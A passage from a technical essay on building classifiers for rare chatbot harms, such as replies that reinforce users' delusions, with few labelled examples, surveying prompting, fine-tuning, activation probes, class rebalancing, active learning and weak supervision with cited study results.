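Scores were much lower on conversations than on single messages. This matters for the delusion detector because whether a reply reinforces a delusion often depends on what the user said much earlier, and the longest inputs in the chatbot datasets were only four messages.

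The dataset on controversial questions is closer to the case of a new harm, because no data existed and an expert wrote all 150 answers. With 80 training examples, PaLM's AUC was 0.96 for recognising a neutral answer and 0.94 for recognising one that covered several perspectives. The best few-shot prompts reached 0.87 and 0.84. These results are encouraging for a team willing to write its own examples, but at most 70 answers were left for testing, and the same expert wrote those too, so real chatbot replies would vary more.

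Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern with between 50 and 5,000 training examples. Tuning on 50 gave a clearly higher AUC than the prompt alone, and adding more brought only gradual improvement. They kept the written policy and its examples in the prompt while tuning the prefix, which worked slightly better than tuning without them (an AUC of 0.951 against 0.938 for the 62-billion-parameter model at 5,000 examples). They also noticed that tuning brought the verdicts closer to the raters' labels but sometimes overrode subtleties of language that the untuned model had caught.

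Both studies date from 2023, and newer models apply a written policy much better than PaLM did. Labelled examples probably still help where the policy is vague, but 80 of them add less to a 2026 model that reasons before answering, and neither study can show how much less.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change far more of a model's behaviour than a prefix can, but the model can also memorise a small dataset more easily. Mozes and colleagues saw this overfitting when they fine-tuned large models on small datasets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared activation probes with fine-tuned models at several training set sizes. The probes needed less data than a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about as much as a 1-billion-parameter one.

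With tens of thousands of labels, fine-tuning does much better. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3.5 model on their posts and got an average precision of 77%, compared with 65% for few-shot prompting. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on about 30,000 prompt-response pairs, which raised its F1 from 0.25 to 0.81. These results don't show at what point between 80 and 30,000 labels fine-tuning starts to outperform few-shot prompting.

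A fine-tuned model is also harder to correct when the definition of the harm changes. After Lu and colleagues changed their policy, their fine-tuned model's average precision dropped from 77% to 65%, even though its training had included policy information. This is a good reason to delay fine-tuning while the definition of a harm is still changing every few weeks.

Unlabelled text can improve a classifier when labelled examples are few. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained safety classifiers on labelled and unlabelled examples together. Such methods typically alter a text slightly and train the model to give both versions the same label. Alterations designed for the safety task worked much better than general-purpose ones, which can change the correct label. In the case of delusions, for example, dropping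 the words "in my novel" can turn a harmless reply into a violation.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of activations for every token, usually with several thousand numbers. A linear probe turns these into a probability. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give the standard form, which first averages the activations *h* over the *T* tokens and then weighs the result:

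> *z* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T) ÷ *T*
>
> *s* = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*_D*z*_D
>
> *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *D* is the number of activations per token, *p* is the estimated probability that the text is a positive example, and training chooses only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If *D* is 4,000, the probe has 4,001 numbers to learn, far more than 80 examples can determine, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small.

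Probes can work with only a few labelled examples because many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of a model's activations. One simple kind of probe averages the activations of the known positives and, separately, those of the known negatives, then checks which average a new text's activations are closer to. It can run with a single positive example.

Oldfield and colleagues also built a more flexible probe that multiplies activations together, but they trained it on tens of thousands of labelled prompts. A simpler probe is probably better when there is little data. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe that just averages over tokens did best on their smallest training sets, and that probes that learn which tokens to attend to needed more data to outperform it. A team without access to activations can train a similar small classifier on text embeddings, the vectors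 that some models produce to represent a whole text, as *LionGuard 2* (2025) does.

### Ten positives and many negatives

For a rare harm, positive examples are scarce but negatives are easy to collect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained several kinds of probe to recognise spam emails and dishonest answers. For each number of positives, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

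With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose by 9 points on spam and 3 points on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC almost disappeared.

This suggests a way to get negatives for the delusion detector without labelling them. If one conversation in 1,300 is a severe case, as in Sharma and colleagues' data, 1,750 random conversations would contain only one or two, so the team could treat them all as negatives. But most random conversations are about topics such as recipes or code, and a probe can learn to separate those from delusions without learning the distinctions the policy makes. The team would also need difficult negatives, such as fiction and sympathetic replies that don't confirm a delusion.

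Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10 points, about as much as doubling the real examples. Generating ten or twenty times as many emails reduced performance, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

Results on a real harm would probably be worse, for several reasons. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model itself could classify correctly. The averages cover only the five best probes they tried, and a team with three positives wouldn't know in advance which those were. The benefit of extra negatives also didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, where recall fell by 3 points with 1 to 10 positives and by 6 points with 50 to 150.

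Probes can perform much worse on harder tasks, even with plenty of data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that F1 scores for probes on a single Llama model ranged from 99% on one public safety benchmark to 83% on another. A delusion detector has to distinguish agreement with a delusion from sympathy, which is probably harder than spotting a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training).

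### Probes or prompts?

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with prompted language models on "high-stakes" conversations, where a bad answer could cause serious harm. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most drawn from real use. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The probe needed about a millionth as much compute to run because it reused activations the chatbot had already produced.

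Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so 43% recall at a 1% false positive rate means a precision of 98%. If only one conversation in 1,300 were high-stakes, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3%, or 30 false alarms for every case caught. Actual precision might be even lower, because the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets.

A few labelled examples from the domain where the probe will be used helped a lot. Adding 32 examples from the test domains, half of them positive, improved the probes, and with more examples the probes overtook the best prompted model on AUC. That comparison favours the probes, because McKenzie and colleagues didn't give those examples to the prompted or fine-tuned models. The generated conversations were still useful when 256 domain examples were available.

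Probes can also react to single words. One of their probes rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but the rating changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". A delusion probe trained on 40 positive examples could easily react the same way to "consciousness" or "frequency". Testing it on messages about physics homework and radio repair would quickly show whether it does.

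Tillman and Mossing combined the two approaches. They followed the passage with a question, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer. They suggest the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that point. This prompted probe needed fewer labels than any other probe they tested, and its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when labels were scarce.

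Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, and the probes beat it only with enough training data. The baseline could have been stronger, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into the prompt's wording and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. With only a handful of labels, it therefore makes sense to start with the prompted model's answer and use a probe only if it does better.

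In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) measured what the added question contributes by testing three open models on kinds of attack that were absent from the probes' training data. Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUC by 3 to 4 points for Llama and Gemma, but by less than 1 point for Qwen. Asking it to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked almost as well, though naming the real categories improved recall at a strict false positive rate. These probes had thousands of training examples, so it's unclear whether a more precise question matters more when labels are few.

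A prompted probe takes more compute than an ordinary one if the model has to reprocess the whole passage. David and Fomin avoid this by adding a 29-token instruction to the conversation the model has already processed, reading the activations, and discarding the instruction before the chatbot replies.

Long conversations are a further difficulty. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from one harmful sentence, so they designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead.

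The delusion detector may avoid some of this dilution because its policy applies only to the latest reply. The probe could average over that reply's tokens alone, since their activations already reflect the earlier messages. For the same reason, the activations would differ from those in short conversations, so the team would still need some long examples in training.

### The luck of the sample

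With few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones the team has. Mozes and colleagues found that the performance of few-shot prompts varied widely with the choice of examples. The same problem affects training. Suppose a fifth of harmful replies reinforce beliefs about being watched. A random sample of ten positives has an 11% chance of containing none of these, and a sample of three has a 51% chance. The detector might then miss that whole group, and a gold set of similar size might not reveal it. Deliberately choosing which items to label can reduce this risk.

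Training also adds randomness. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on the same data from different random starting points varied widely, especially the more complex ones, so they trained many and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. A team with ten positive examples can hardly spare any for validation. For this reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments and fixed their probes' settings in advance.

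A team can measure how much its detector depends on individual examples by training it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the labels each time, and running all ten versions on the same thousand unlabelled replies. If the versions disagree on a reply, the detector's decision there depends on one or two examples. Agreement on almost all the replies is reassuring but not conclusive, because all ten versions share any gaps in the labelled examples.

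### When positives are a few percent of the data

Once a team has collected a larger set, positives may still make up only a few percent of it. Ordinary training can then drift towards never flagging anything, because that is right on almost every example. Mishra and colleagues met this problem when they trained classifiers to recognise responses that comply with a malicious request. Of their 29,710 training examples, fewer than 4%, or about 1,100, were harmful. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

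- **Weighted loss** makes a mistake on a positive count for more.
- **Oversampling** repeats the positives. To bring them up to 20% of the data, each had to appear six or seven times.
- **Undersampling** discards negatives. Reaching 20% this way meant giving up about 24,000 of them.
- **Weighted oversampling** combines the first two.
- **Focal loss** reduces the influence of examples the model already gets right with confidence.

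No training method was best for all five classifiers. Judged mainly by recall on validation data, weighted loss was best for Llama Guard, oversampling for two others, focal loss for a fourth, and ordinary training for the fifth. The validation set had only about 190 positive examples, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

With only a handful of positives, weighting the loss is a reasonable default. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that it worked better than weighting the sampling, and undersampling would discard the negatives that helped their probes. They weighted the loss so that both classes had the same total weight. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive would count 175 times as much as each negative.

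Rebalancing the data also inflates the scores. A model trained as if half of all items were positive will overestimate how likely a positive is in real traffic. If positives and negatives otherwise look the same as in training, the correction is:

> real odds = model's odds × (odds of a positive in traffic ÷ odds of a positive in training)

Suppose the detector gives a reply a score of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1. The odds of a positive were 1 to 1 in training, but they are 1 to 1,299 in traffic. The corrected odds are 99 ÷ 1,299, or about 0.076, so the reply has roughly a 7% chance of being a violation. A team that blocked every reply scoring above 0.99 could still block many harmless ones.

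## Which examples should people label first?

Psychiatrists who label randomly chosen chatbot replies will spend nearly all their time reading recipes and homework help. Active learning avoids most of this by using the current detector to choose which replies to label, and even a poor detector helps. Suppose a prompted model does as well on severe delusion cases as McKenzie and colleagues' best prompted model did on high-stakes conversations, with 55% recall at a 1% false positive rate. At a base rate of one in 1,300, about 4% of the conversations it flags would be real cases. Labellers would find 100 positives in about 2,500 flagged conversations, but would need to label 130,000 chosen at random to find as many.

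### The loop

Active learning usually works like this:

1. Collect a large pool of unlabelled items and a small labelled set that contains some positives.
2. Train a detector on the labelled set. In the first round, a prompted model can take its place.
3. Score every item in the pool.
4. Select a batch of items using the scores, the content of the items, or both.
5. Have people label the batch, and add it to the labelled set.
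6. Return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the detector stops improving on the gold set.

In practice, labelling often stops when the budget runs out. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed people who work on language technology and collected details of 33 recent projects with human labellers. Of these projects, 39% stopped when the budget was gone, 30% stopped after a check against a gold standard, and only 12% used an automatic stopping rule.

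Most of the research concerns step 4. There are four basic ways to select a batch, and a team can mix them.

| Rule | What it selects | Use when positives are rare | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Items with scores nearest 0.5 | Shows the detector where the boundary lies | Relies on scores that an early detector often gets wrong |
| High-score sampling | Items scoring above a threshold | Collects positives and exposes false alarms | Finds more of what the detector already recognises |
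| Diversity sampling | Items unlike the labelled ones, or unlike one another | Can reach kinds of harm that nobody has labelled | Most unusual items are harmless |
| Random share | Any item, with equal probability | Keeps part of the data representative of traffic | Finds almost no positives |

For the delusion detector, uncertainty sampling might select a reply that calls the user's theory of gravity "worth taking seriously". High-score sampling would select clear violations, along with harmless replies that the detector wrongly scores as likely violations. Markov and colleagues describe such an error in OpenAI's moderation model, which tended to classify the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. Of 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were hateful. People labelling high-scoring items would find such mistakes, and the corrected labels would train the model not to treat the phrase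 alone as hateful.

If half of the training examples were positive, a score of 0.5 also corresponds to a real probability of less than 0.1% after correcting for the base rate. The "uncertain" items in an early round may therefore be nearly all negatives. Labeling them can still be useful because they are the negatives that the detector cannot easily distinguish from positives, but a team that needs positives should label high-scoring items first.

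Some methods combine these rules. Google's GIST algorithm (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, *Introducing GIST*, 2026) selects a subset of data that is both useful and diverse, with a mathematical guarantee of its quality. The guarantee depends on how the team measures usefulness, so the subset may still miss a harm that the measure doesn't capture.

### OpenAI's three pipelines

For its 2022 moderation system, OpenAI took a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information, and scored the sample with its latest model. Three parallel pipelines then selected items for labeling. The first sampled at random, the second sampled at random from items scoring above a threshold for each category, and the third took the items with scores closest to 0.5.

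Markov and colleagues at OpenAI combined the selected items and sampled from them again, weighting each group of items that shared certain metadata by the square root of its size. If one source supplied 10,000 items and another 100, the larger source would get ten times the weight instead of a hundred times. This adds some diversity with little computation. They didn't try a proper diversity method because it would have needed too much computation. They also adjusted the mix of pipelines as the traffic and their priorities changed.

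The test started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 production samples, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. The researchers ran the whole procedure once with active learning and once with random selection. The last two columns of the table show how many labels it would take to find 100 positives at each rate.

| Category | Random (%) | Active (%) | Labels for 100, random | Labels for 100, active |
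|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49 | 25.53 | 6,700 | 390 |
| Harassment | 0.55 | 6.41 | 18,000 | 1,600 |
| Violence | 0.48 | 9.92 | 21,000 | 1,000 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25 | 4.27 | 40,000 | 2,300 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24 | 2.42 | 42,000 | 4,100 |
| Hateful content | 0.17 | 3.09 | 59,000 | 3,200 |
| Self-harm | 0.09 | 1.85 | 111,000 | 5,400 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03 | 0.67 | 333,000 | 15,000 |

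When OpenAI used active learning to choose which examples to label, it found positives 10 to 22 times as often as with random sampling. At half a minute per label, finding 100 positives for self-harm would take about 45 hours instead of 930. A team working on one harm might find positives even faster, because OpenAI divided its labels among eight categories.

The multipliers for the rarest categories are rough. If the random percentages come from the roughly 6,000 items that people labelled in that run, they are based on about five cases of self-harm and two hateful threats. One more hateful threat in the random sample would have reduced the multiplier of 22 to about 15.

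Over the three rounds, the detector improved more with active learning than with random selection in every category. Markov and colleagues report that its precision-recall score improved up to tenfold for rare categories. A tenfold gain is easier when the score starts very low, as it did for OpenAI's self-harm detector before it trained on real traffic. The validation set had only about 5,500 production samples. If those were drawn at random, about five would have involved self-harm, so that category's scores could have changed a lot by chance.

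The experiment compared the whole mixture with random sampling, so it doesn't show how much each pipeline contributed. It is still strong evidence for letting even a weak model choose which examples people label. The first model was trained only on public data, which matched OpenAI's traffic poorly, yet the selected batches contained a much higher share of positives than random samples did.

OpenAI also selected which labels to audit, because a random sample is uninformative when almost all labels are correct negatives. For each category, auditors checked ten items labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 0.5. From time to time, the team split its training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. People then audited a random portion of the items where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong,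 they relabelled every item in the flagged group.

### Close pairs with opposite labels

OpenAI had to find or generate training data for its first model. A language model prompted with a description of the harm can now do that model's job. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google did this for unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait.

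A prompted model first labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign. Fewer than 1% are actually clickbait, and the model misses many of those. An algorithm then groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model's labels are probably unreliable. The system finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels in these overlaps and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritizes those that cover more of the pool. Choosing pairs along the boundary between the labels resembles uncertainty sampling, and drawing them from many clusters adds diversity.

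The system splits the experts' labels at random, using some to evaluate the model and the rest to fine-tune it. The fine-tuned model then labels the pool again. The process ends when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or when it stops improving.

For the delusion detector, such a pair might be the reply about the star and a nearly identical reply to a user who really is writing a novel. If the clusters take the earlier messages into account, the psychiatrists would see the distinction described in rule 4 of the policy.

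Google compared models fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowd labels with models fine-tuned on 250 to 450 expert labels. The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Model size | Task | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
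| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did only as well with a few hundred expert labels as it had with 100,000 labels, though it needed far fewer of them. The larger model improved by 55–65% with the expert labels. Every model stopped improving well before it agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with one another.

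In these experiments, the reduction in data was between 220 and 400 times. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, which Krause and Chang say needed up to 10,000 times less data for the same or better quality. They give no accuracy figures for those models.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the selection, because the two sets of labels differed in who made them as well as in which ads they covered. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so a model trained on them learned many mistakes. Those figures may understate how well the crowd usually agrees with the experts, because Google measured them on the selected ads, which are the confusing ones. The crowd data also had far fewer positives, about 5% compared with 40% in the expert data.

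Having the experts label 400 random ads would have helped to separate the causes, but fewer than 1% of ads were clickbait, so they would have found at most about four positives. Some kind of selection was necessary, but Google didn't test whether close pairs work better than labelling the highest-scoring ads. It also tested the models on the selected ads, so the results don't show how well the models would do on ordinary ones.

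Krause and Chang say that experts need to agree with each other at a kappa above about 0.8 before their labels reliably beat crowd labels. The labellers in the studies of delusions and of adolescents' chats reached only 0.55–0.60, which is a bad sign for the delusion detector. The coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but the psychiatrists should probably settle their disagreements about the policy before they label hundreds of close pairs, because they are most likely to disagree on those.

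### The person who defines the harm also labels

Another way to get consistent labels is to have one person define the concept and label all the examples. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Agile Modeling*, with 14 volunteers who each built an image classifier. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as pie charts, to matters of judgement, such as "gourmet tuna" or "healthy dish".

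The volunteer began with a few phrases describing what belonged to the concept and what didn't, for example "seared tuna" and "canned tuna". A model that represents images and text in the same space retrieved the 100 nearest images for each phrase, and the volunteer labelled 100 of them. The system trained a small network on those labels, applied it to 10 million images, and showed the volunteer the 100 images with the least certain predictions. After five rounds of this, the volunteer had labelled 600 images. The process took 24 minutes on average, including training.

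With the first 100 labels, the classifier did about as well as the image-text model working from the phrases alone. After 24 minutes it did 16% better. Smaller batches gave better results for the same number of labels because the classifier updated more often, but the volunteers had to wait more often while it trained.

Stretcu and colleagues also had crowd workers label images, following instructions written by the volunteers. On the seven hardest concepts, the volunteer's 600 labels produced a better classifier than 3,000 crowd labels. Both groups labelled images selected by the system, so this comparison is better evidence of the labeller's value than Google's. The test set also used the volunteer's own judgements, so "better" here means closer to what that person had in mind. That is the aim for a concept like gourmet tuna, but a delusion policy has to work for people who disagree with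 its author. A detector trained on one psychiatrist's labels might reproduce views that the other two reject.

The 24 minutes won't apply to conversations either, because the volunteers were labelling images, at 1.7 seconds each. If reading a conversation takes a minute, 600 labels take ten hours, which the people who wrote the policy could still do themselves. They would also notice cases that the policy doesn't cover, and could fix the wording before anyone else started labelling.

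### Harms that the first model can't see

A detector can select useful examples to label only from the kinds of item it already partly recognises. Suppose the team found its first positives by searching for "awakening" and "resonance". The detector learns to recognise mystical conversations, but it scores a reply agreeing that the neighbours are listening through the walls close to zero. No one labels that reply, because its score is neither uncertain nor high. The next detector has the same gap, but looks more reliable because it was trained on more labels.

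Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, 1.34% of which were hate speech against a religious group. They started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 harmless ones. They ran ten rounds of 100 labels with different selection rules, then measured how much hate speech the final detector caught, both against Muslims and against the groups missing from the starting comments.

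| Selection rule | Recall, missing groups | Recall, Muslims | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, nearest 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Core-Set, farthest from any labelled item | 16% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, then picks the items this classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled. It doesn't use the detector's predictions about which items are hateful. Over the ten rounds, it found 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about the missing groups. Uncertainty sampling found 69, 39% of them about those groups.

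Even when Silcock and Löwe started with hate speech against all the groups, uncertainty sampling produced a detector that caught only 5% of positives. The method seems to do badly whenever the detector is too weak for its scores to mean much, and a biased start makes this worse. Looking for unusual items doesn't always help either. Core-Set does that too, and it did no better than random selection on the missing groups. Silcock and Löwe can't explain the difference.

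The problem doesn't arise on every task. In a test on news articles, the rare class combined world news and sport, and the starting set contained no sport. All eight active strategies still caught 86–91% of the sports articles by the end. Sport is easy to recognise once a few examples have labels, but a reply that reinforces a delusion is probably harder to recognise, like the hate speech. The detectors in these tests were also small, and fewer than one in five of the comments they flagged as religious hate speech actually were, whichever rule selected the data. A detector built on a 2026 language model should recognise the harm better from the start, though nobody has run this test with one.

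A random share can't fill such gaps at very low base rates. If a fifth of severe cases involve beliefs about being watched, 1,000 random conversations would contain an average of 0.15 such cases. Varying the starting set is more practical. The team could write search phrases for each kind of delusion its psychiatrists know about, as the volunteers did for tuna, and have a prompted model score the pool. The prompted model works from the policy, so it doesn't inherit the bias of the first positives, though it will miss some kinds of cases too.

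A prompted model helps more when it does the task well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, combined a large pretrained model's predictions with those of a small model. They used the large model's label for items where the combined prediction was confident and had people label the uncertain ones. On a 10-category image dataset with uneven classes, this reached about 80% accuracy with a tenth of the labels, against 73% for the best older method. But the large model had reached 80% on its own. On the text datasets, where the large model alone scored between 7% and 54%, the combined method was no better than the best older methods. A team can check its prompted model on the gold set before relying on it to choose examples.

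### Selected examples don't look like traffic

Active learning deliberately selects an unrepresentative set of examples for people to label. In OpenAI's test, about 40% of the selected items violated some policy, compared with 3.4% of randomly selected ones. The simple base-rate correction doesn't work properly for a detector trained on such a set, because the selected negatives are mostly confusing examples.

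*Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) tested uncertainty sampling with two simple text classifiers and found no evidence that the final set over-represented some classes. But a set can have the right number of positives and still contain no examples of one kind of delusion, so this result doesn't resolve Silcock and Löwe's concern.

Importance weights can undo a known bias. If an item had probability π of selection, it counts 1 ÷ π times:

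> estimated share of positives = (sum of 1 ÷ π over labelled positives) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ π over all labelled items)

Suppose a pool contains 100,000 replies, and the detector scores 1,000 of them above the threshold. The team labels a random half of those and a random 1% of the other 99,000. It finds 200 violations among the 500 high-scoring replies and one among the 990 low-scoring replies. Without weights, the estimated violation rate is 201 out of 1,490, or 13.5%. With weights, each high-scoring violation counts twice and the low-scoring one counts 100 times, which gives an estimated 500 violations in 100,000 replies, or 0.5%.

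Pinterest uses such weights to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. According to thenote.app, Pinterest uses risk scores from its enforcement models to help choose which content to sample, and the weights then correct for the uneven sampling. Using the same weights in training makes the detector's mistakes on ordinary traffic count for more.

In the example, a single label could have changed the weighted estimate by a fifth. The estimate would have been 0.4% if the team had missed the one low-scoring violation, and 0.6% if it had found another. The weights also require every item to have had a known, nonzero chance of selection, as Silcock and Löwe point out. A rule that always takes the 100 most uncertain replies gives the others no chance, and a keyword search gives none to replies without the keywords. The team therefore has to build some randomness into the selection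 from the start, because it can't calculate the probabilities afterwards. It also needs a separate random sample for testing.

### How often does selection beat random labelling?

On ordinary classification tasks, active learning often does worse than random selection. In *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, Ghose and Nguyen (2024) tested four selection rules on five datasets with seven combinations of classifier and text representation. Active learning gave a worse F1 than random selection in 52% of comparisons. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, it was worse in only 8%, but the average gain was just 1%. Discriminative active learning, the best rule for the missing religious groups, was worse than random selection in 70% of comparisons.

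These results probably understate the benefit for a rare harm. A random sample contains plenty of both classes when both are common, but almost no positives when only one example in a thousand is positive, so selection has more room to help. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) ran simulations on two datasets of abusive language and found that active learning saved the most labels when abuse made up a smaller share of the data. Active learning doesn't always help with rare harms, though. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on religious hate speech, which made up 1.34% of the data.

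Tests since 2025 suggest that choosing which examples to label matters less as models improve. In *LLM on a Budget*, a 2025 study of small classifiers that learn to imitate a large language model, active selection typically reduced the number of examples DistilBERT needed by 10–20%. Simpler classifiers gained much more. One reached 75% accuracy on a set of news articles after training on 2,200 actively selected examples, but fell short with 6,150 random ones.

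*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when training models of up to 7 billion parameters on people's preferences between answers. It attributes this to modern models already knowing most of what the selected examples would teach. The study tried only one selection strategy. Preference data also has no rare class, so the result applies to picking informative examples, not to finding rare positives. *LAUD* (2025) started its loop with an off-the-shelf language model and ended with fine-tuned models that classified product names better than zero-shot or few-shot prompting did. That comparison shows that training on labels helped, but training on randomly selected examples might have helped too.

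People who have used active learning mostly like it. In a survey by Romberg and colleagues covering 33 projects, respondents called 91% of the projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67%. They would use it again for 28 of the projects. The survey was emailed to hundreds of people who had published on active learning, so respondents probably view it more favourably than most people do.

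For a rare harm, the evidence is strongest for searching for positives, where the gain can be tenfold or more. It is much weaker for refining the choice among informative examples. A team could use most of its early labeling budget on high-scoring items from several different starting points, then add items the detector is uncertain about once it does reasonably well on the gold set.

### Labels chosen for another model

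A team usually keeps its labels longer than the model that selected the examples. It may start with a large prompted model and replace it after a few months with a small, cheap classifier. The items that the large model scores nearest 0.5 might be too hard for the small one, which still needs to be trained on the obvious cases. In the survey, 15% of respondents said this kind of dependence between dataset and model had made active learning less effective than it could have been.

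Ghose and Nguyen found that the choice of classifier and text representation affected the gains from active learning more than the selection rule did. A rule that worked well with one model may therefore add little after that model is replaced. When Stretcu and colleagues replaced the image-text model beneath their classifiers, the average score rose from 0.68 to 0.76, on the same measure of precision and recall that OpenAI used.

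Positives stay useful longer than borderline items, because any future detector for the harm will need them. If the team already knows which small classifier it will end up using, it can let that classifier choose some of each batch. Otherwise, it can train the new model on the existing labels and then run one or two more rounds using the new model's scores. This takes a few hundred labels and shows which easy cases the old model never selected for labeling.

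## Can rules and other noisy signals stand in for human labels?

Even when a detector picks the examples well, a person still has to read each one. Weak supervision avoids most of that reading by combining several cheap sources of labels, each of which is often wrong. *Data Programming* (2016) set out the idea, and Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built the first complete system for it. It works in three steps:

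1. The team writes labelling functions. Each is a rule or model that votes positive or negative on an item, or abstains.
2. A label model estimates how reliable each function is and turns the votes into a probability that the item is positive.
3. The team trains an ordinary classifier on the items and their probabilities.

For the delusion detector, the labelling functions might be:

| Function | Votes positive if | Votes negative if | Abstains if |
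|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rule | The reply contains a phrase such as "your theory overturns physics" | Never | No phrase matches |
| User report | The user or a relative reported the conversation | Never | Nobody reported it |
| Prompted model | A small language model is confident that the reply treats an impossible belief as true | It is confident that the reply doesn't | It is unsure |

Functions need to be able to abstain because a missing signal often means little. Someone who believes the chatbot's flattery is unlikely to report it, so the lack of a report doesn't show that a reply was harmless. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding television interviews with Bernie Sanders. His name in the captions strongly suggests an interview, but its absence isn't evidence either way, because people rarely repeat his name after introducing him.

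The last step is useful even though the votes already give a label. The phrase rule recognises only its own phrases, but a classifier trained on whole replies can learn other wording that tends to appear alongside them. The classifier also needs only the conversation, so it doesn't have to wait for user reports, which may arrive days later. If the label model gives a reply a 72% chance of being a violation, training counts it as 0.72 of a positive and 0.28 of a negative.

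### Estimating reliability without true labels

Suppose three sources always vote, and their accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The team doesn't know these accuracies, but it can count how often each pair of sources agrees. Fu and colleagues showed how to calculate the accuracies from those counts. Let *a* be twice a source's accuracy minus 1, so that a coin toss scores 0 and a perfect source scores 1. The method assumes conditional independence: among items with the same true label, one source's mistakes say nothing about another's. If each source is also as accurate on positives as on negatives, then:

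> *a*₁*a*₂ = 2 × (share of items on which sources 1 and 2 agree) − 1

The other two pairs give similar equations, and solving all three gives:

> *a*₁ = √(*a*₁*a*₂ × *a*₁*a*₃ ÷ *a*₂*a*₃)

In the example, the first two sources agree on 66% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. The three products are therefore 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so *a*₁ is √(0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 0.8, giving the first source an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies, 0.7 and 0.6. Three sources that were usually wrong could have the same agreement rates, so the team also has to assume its sources are better than chance on average.

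Now suppose the first source votes positive on a reply and the other two vote negative. A majority vote says negative. The label model instead multiplies the prior odds, which come from the base rate, by how much likelier each vote is for a positive than for a negative:

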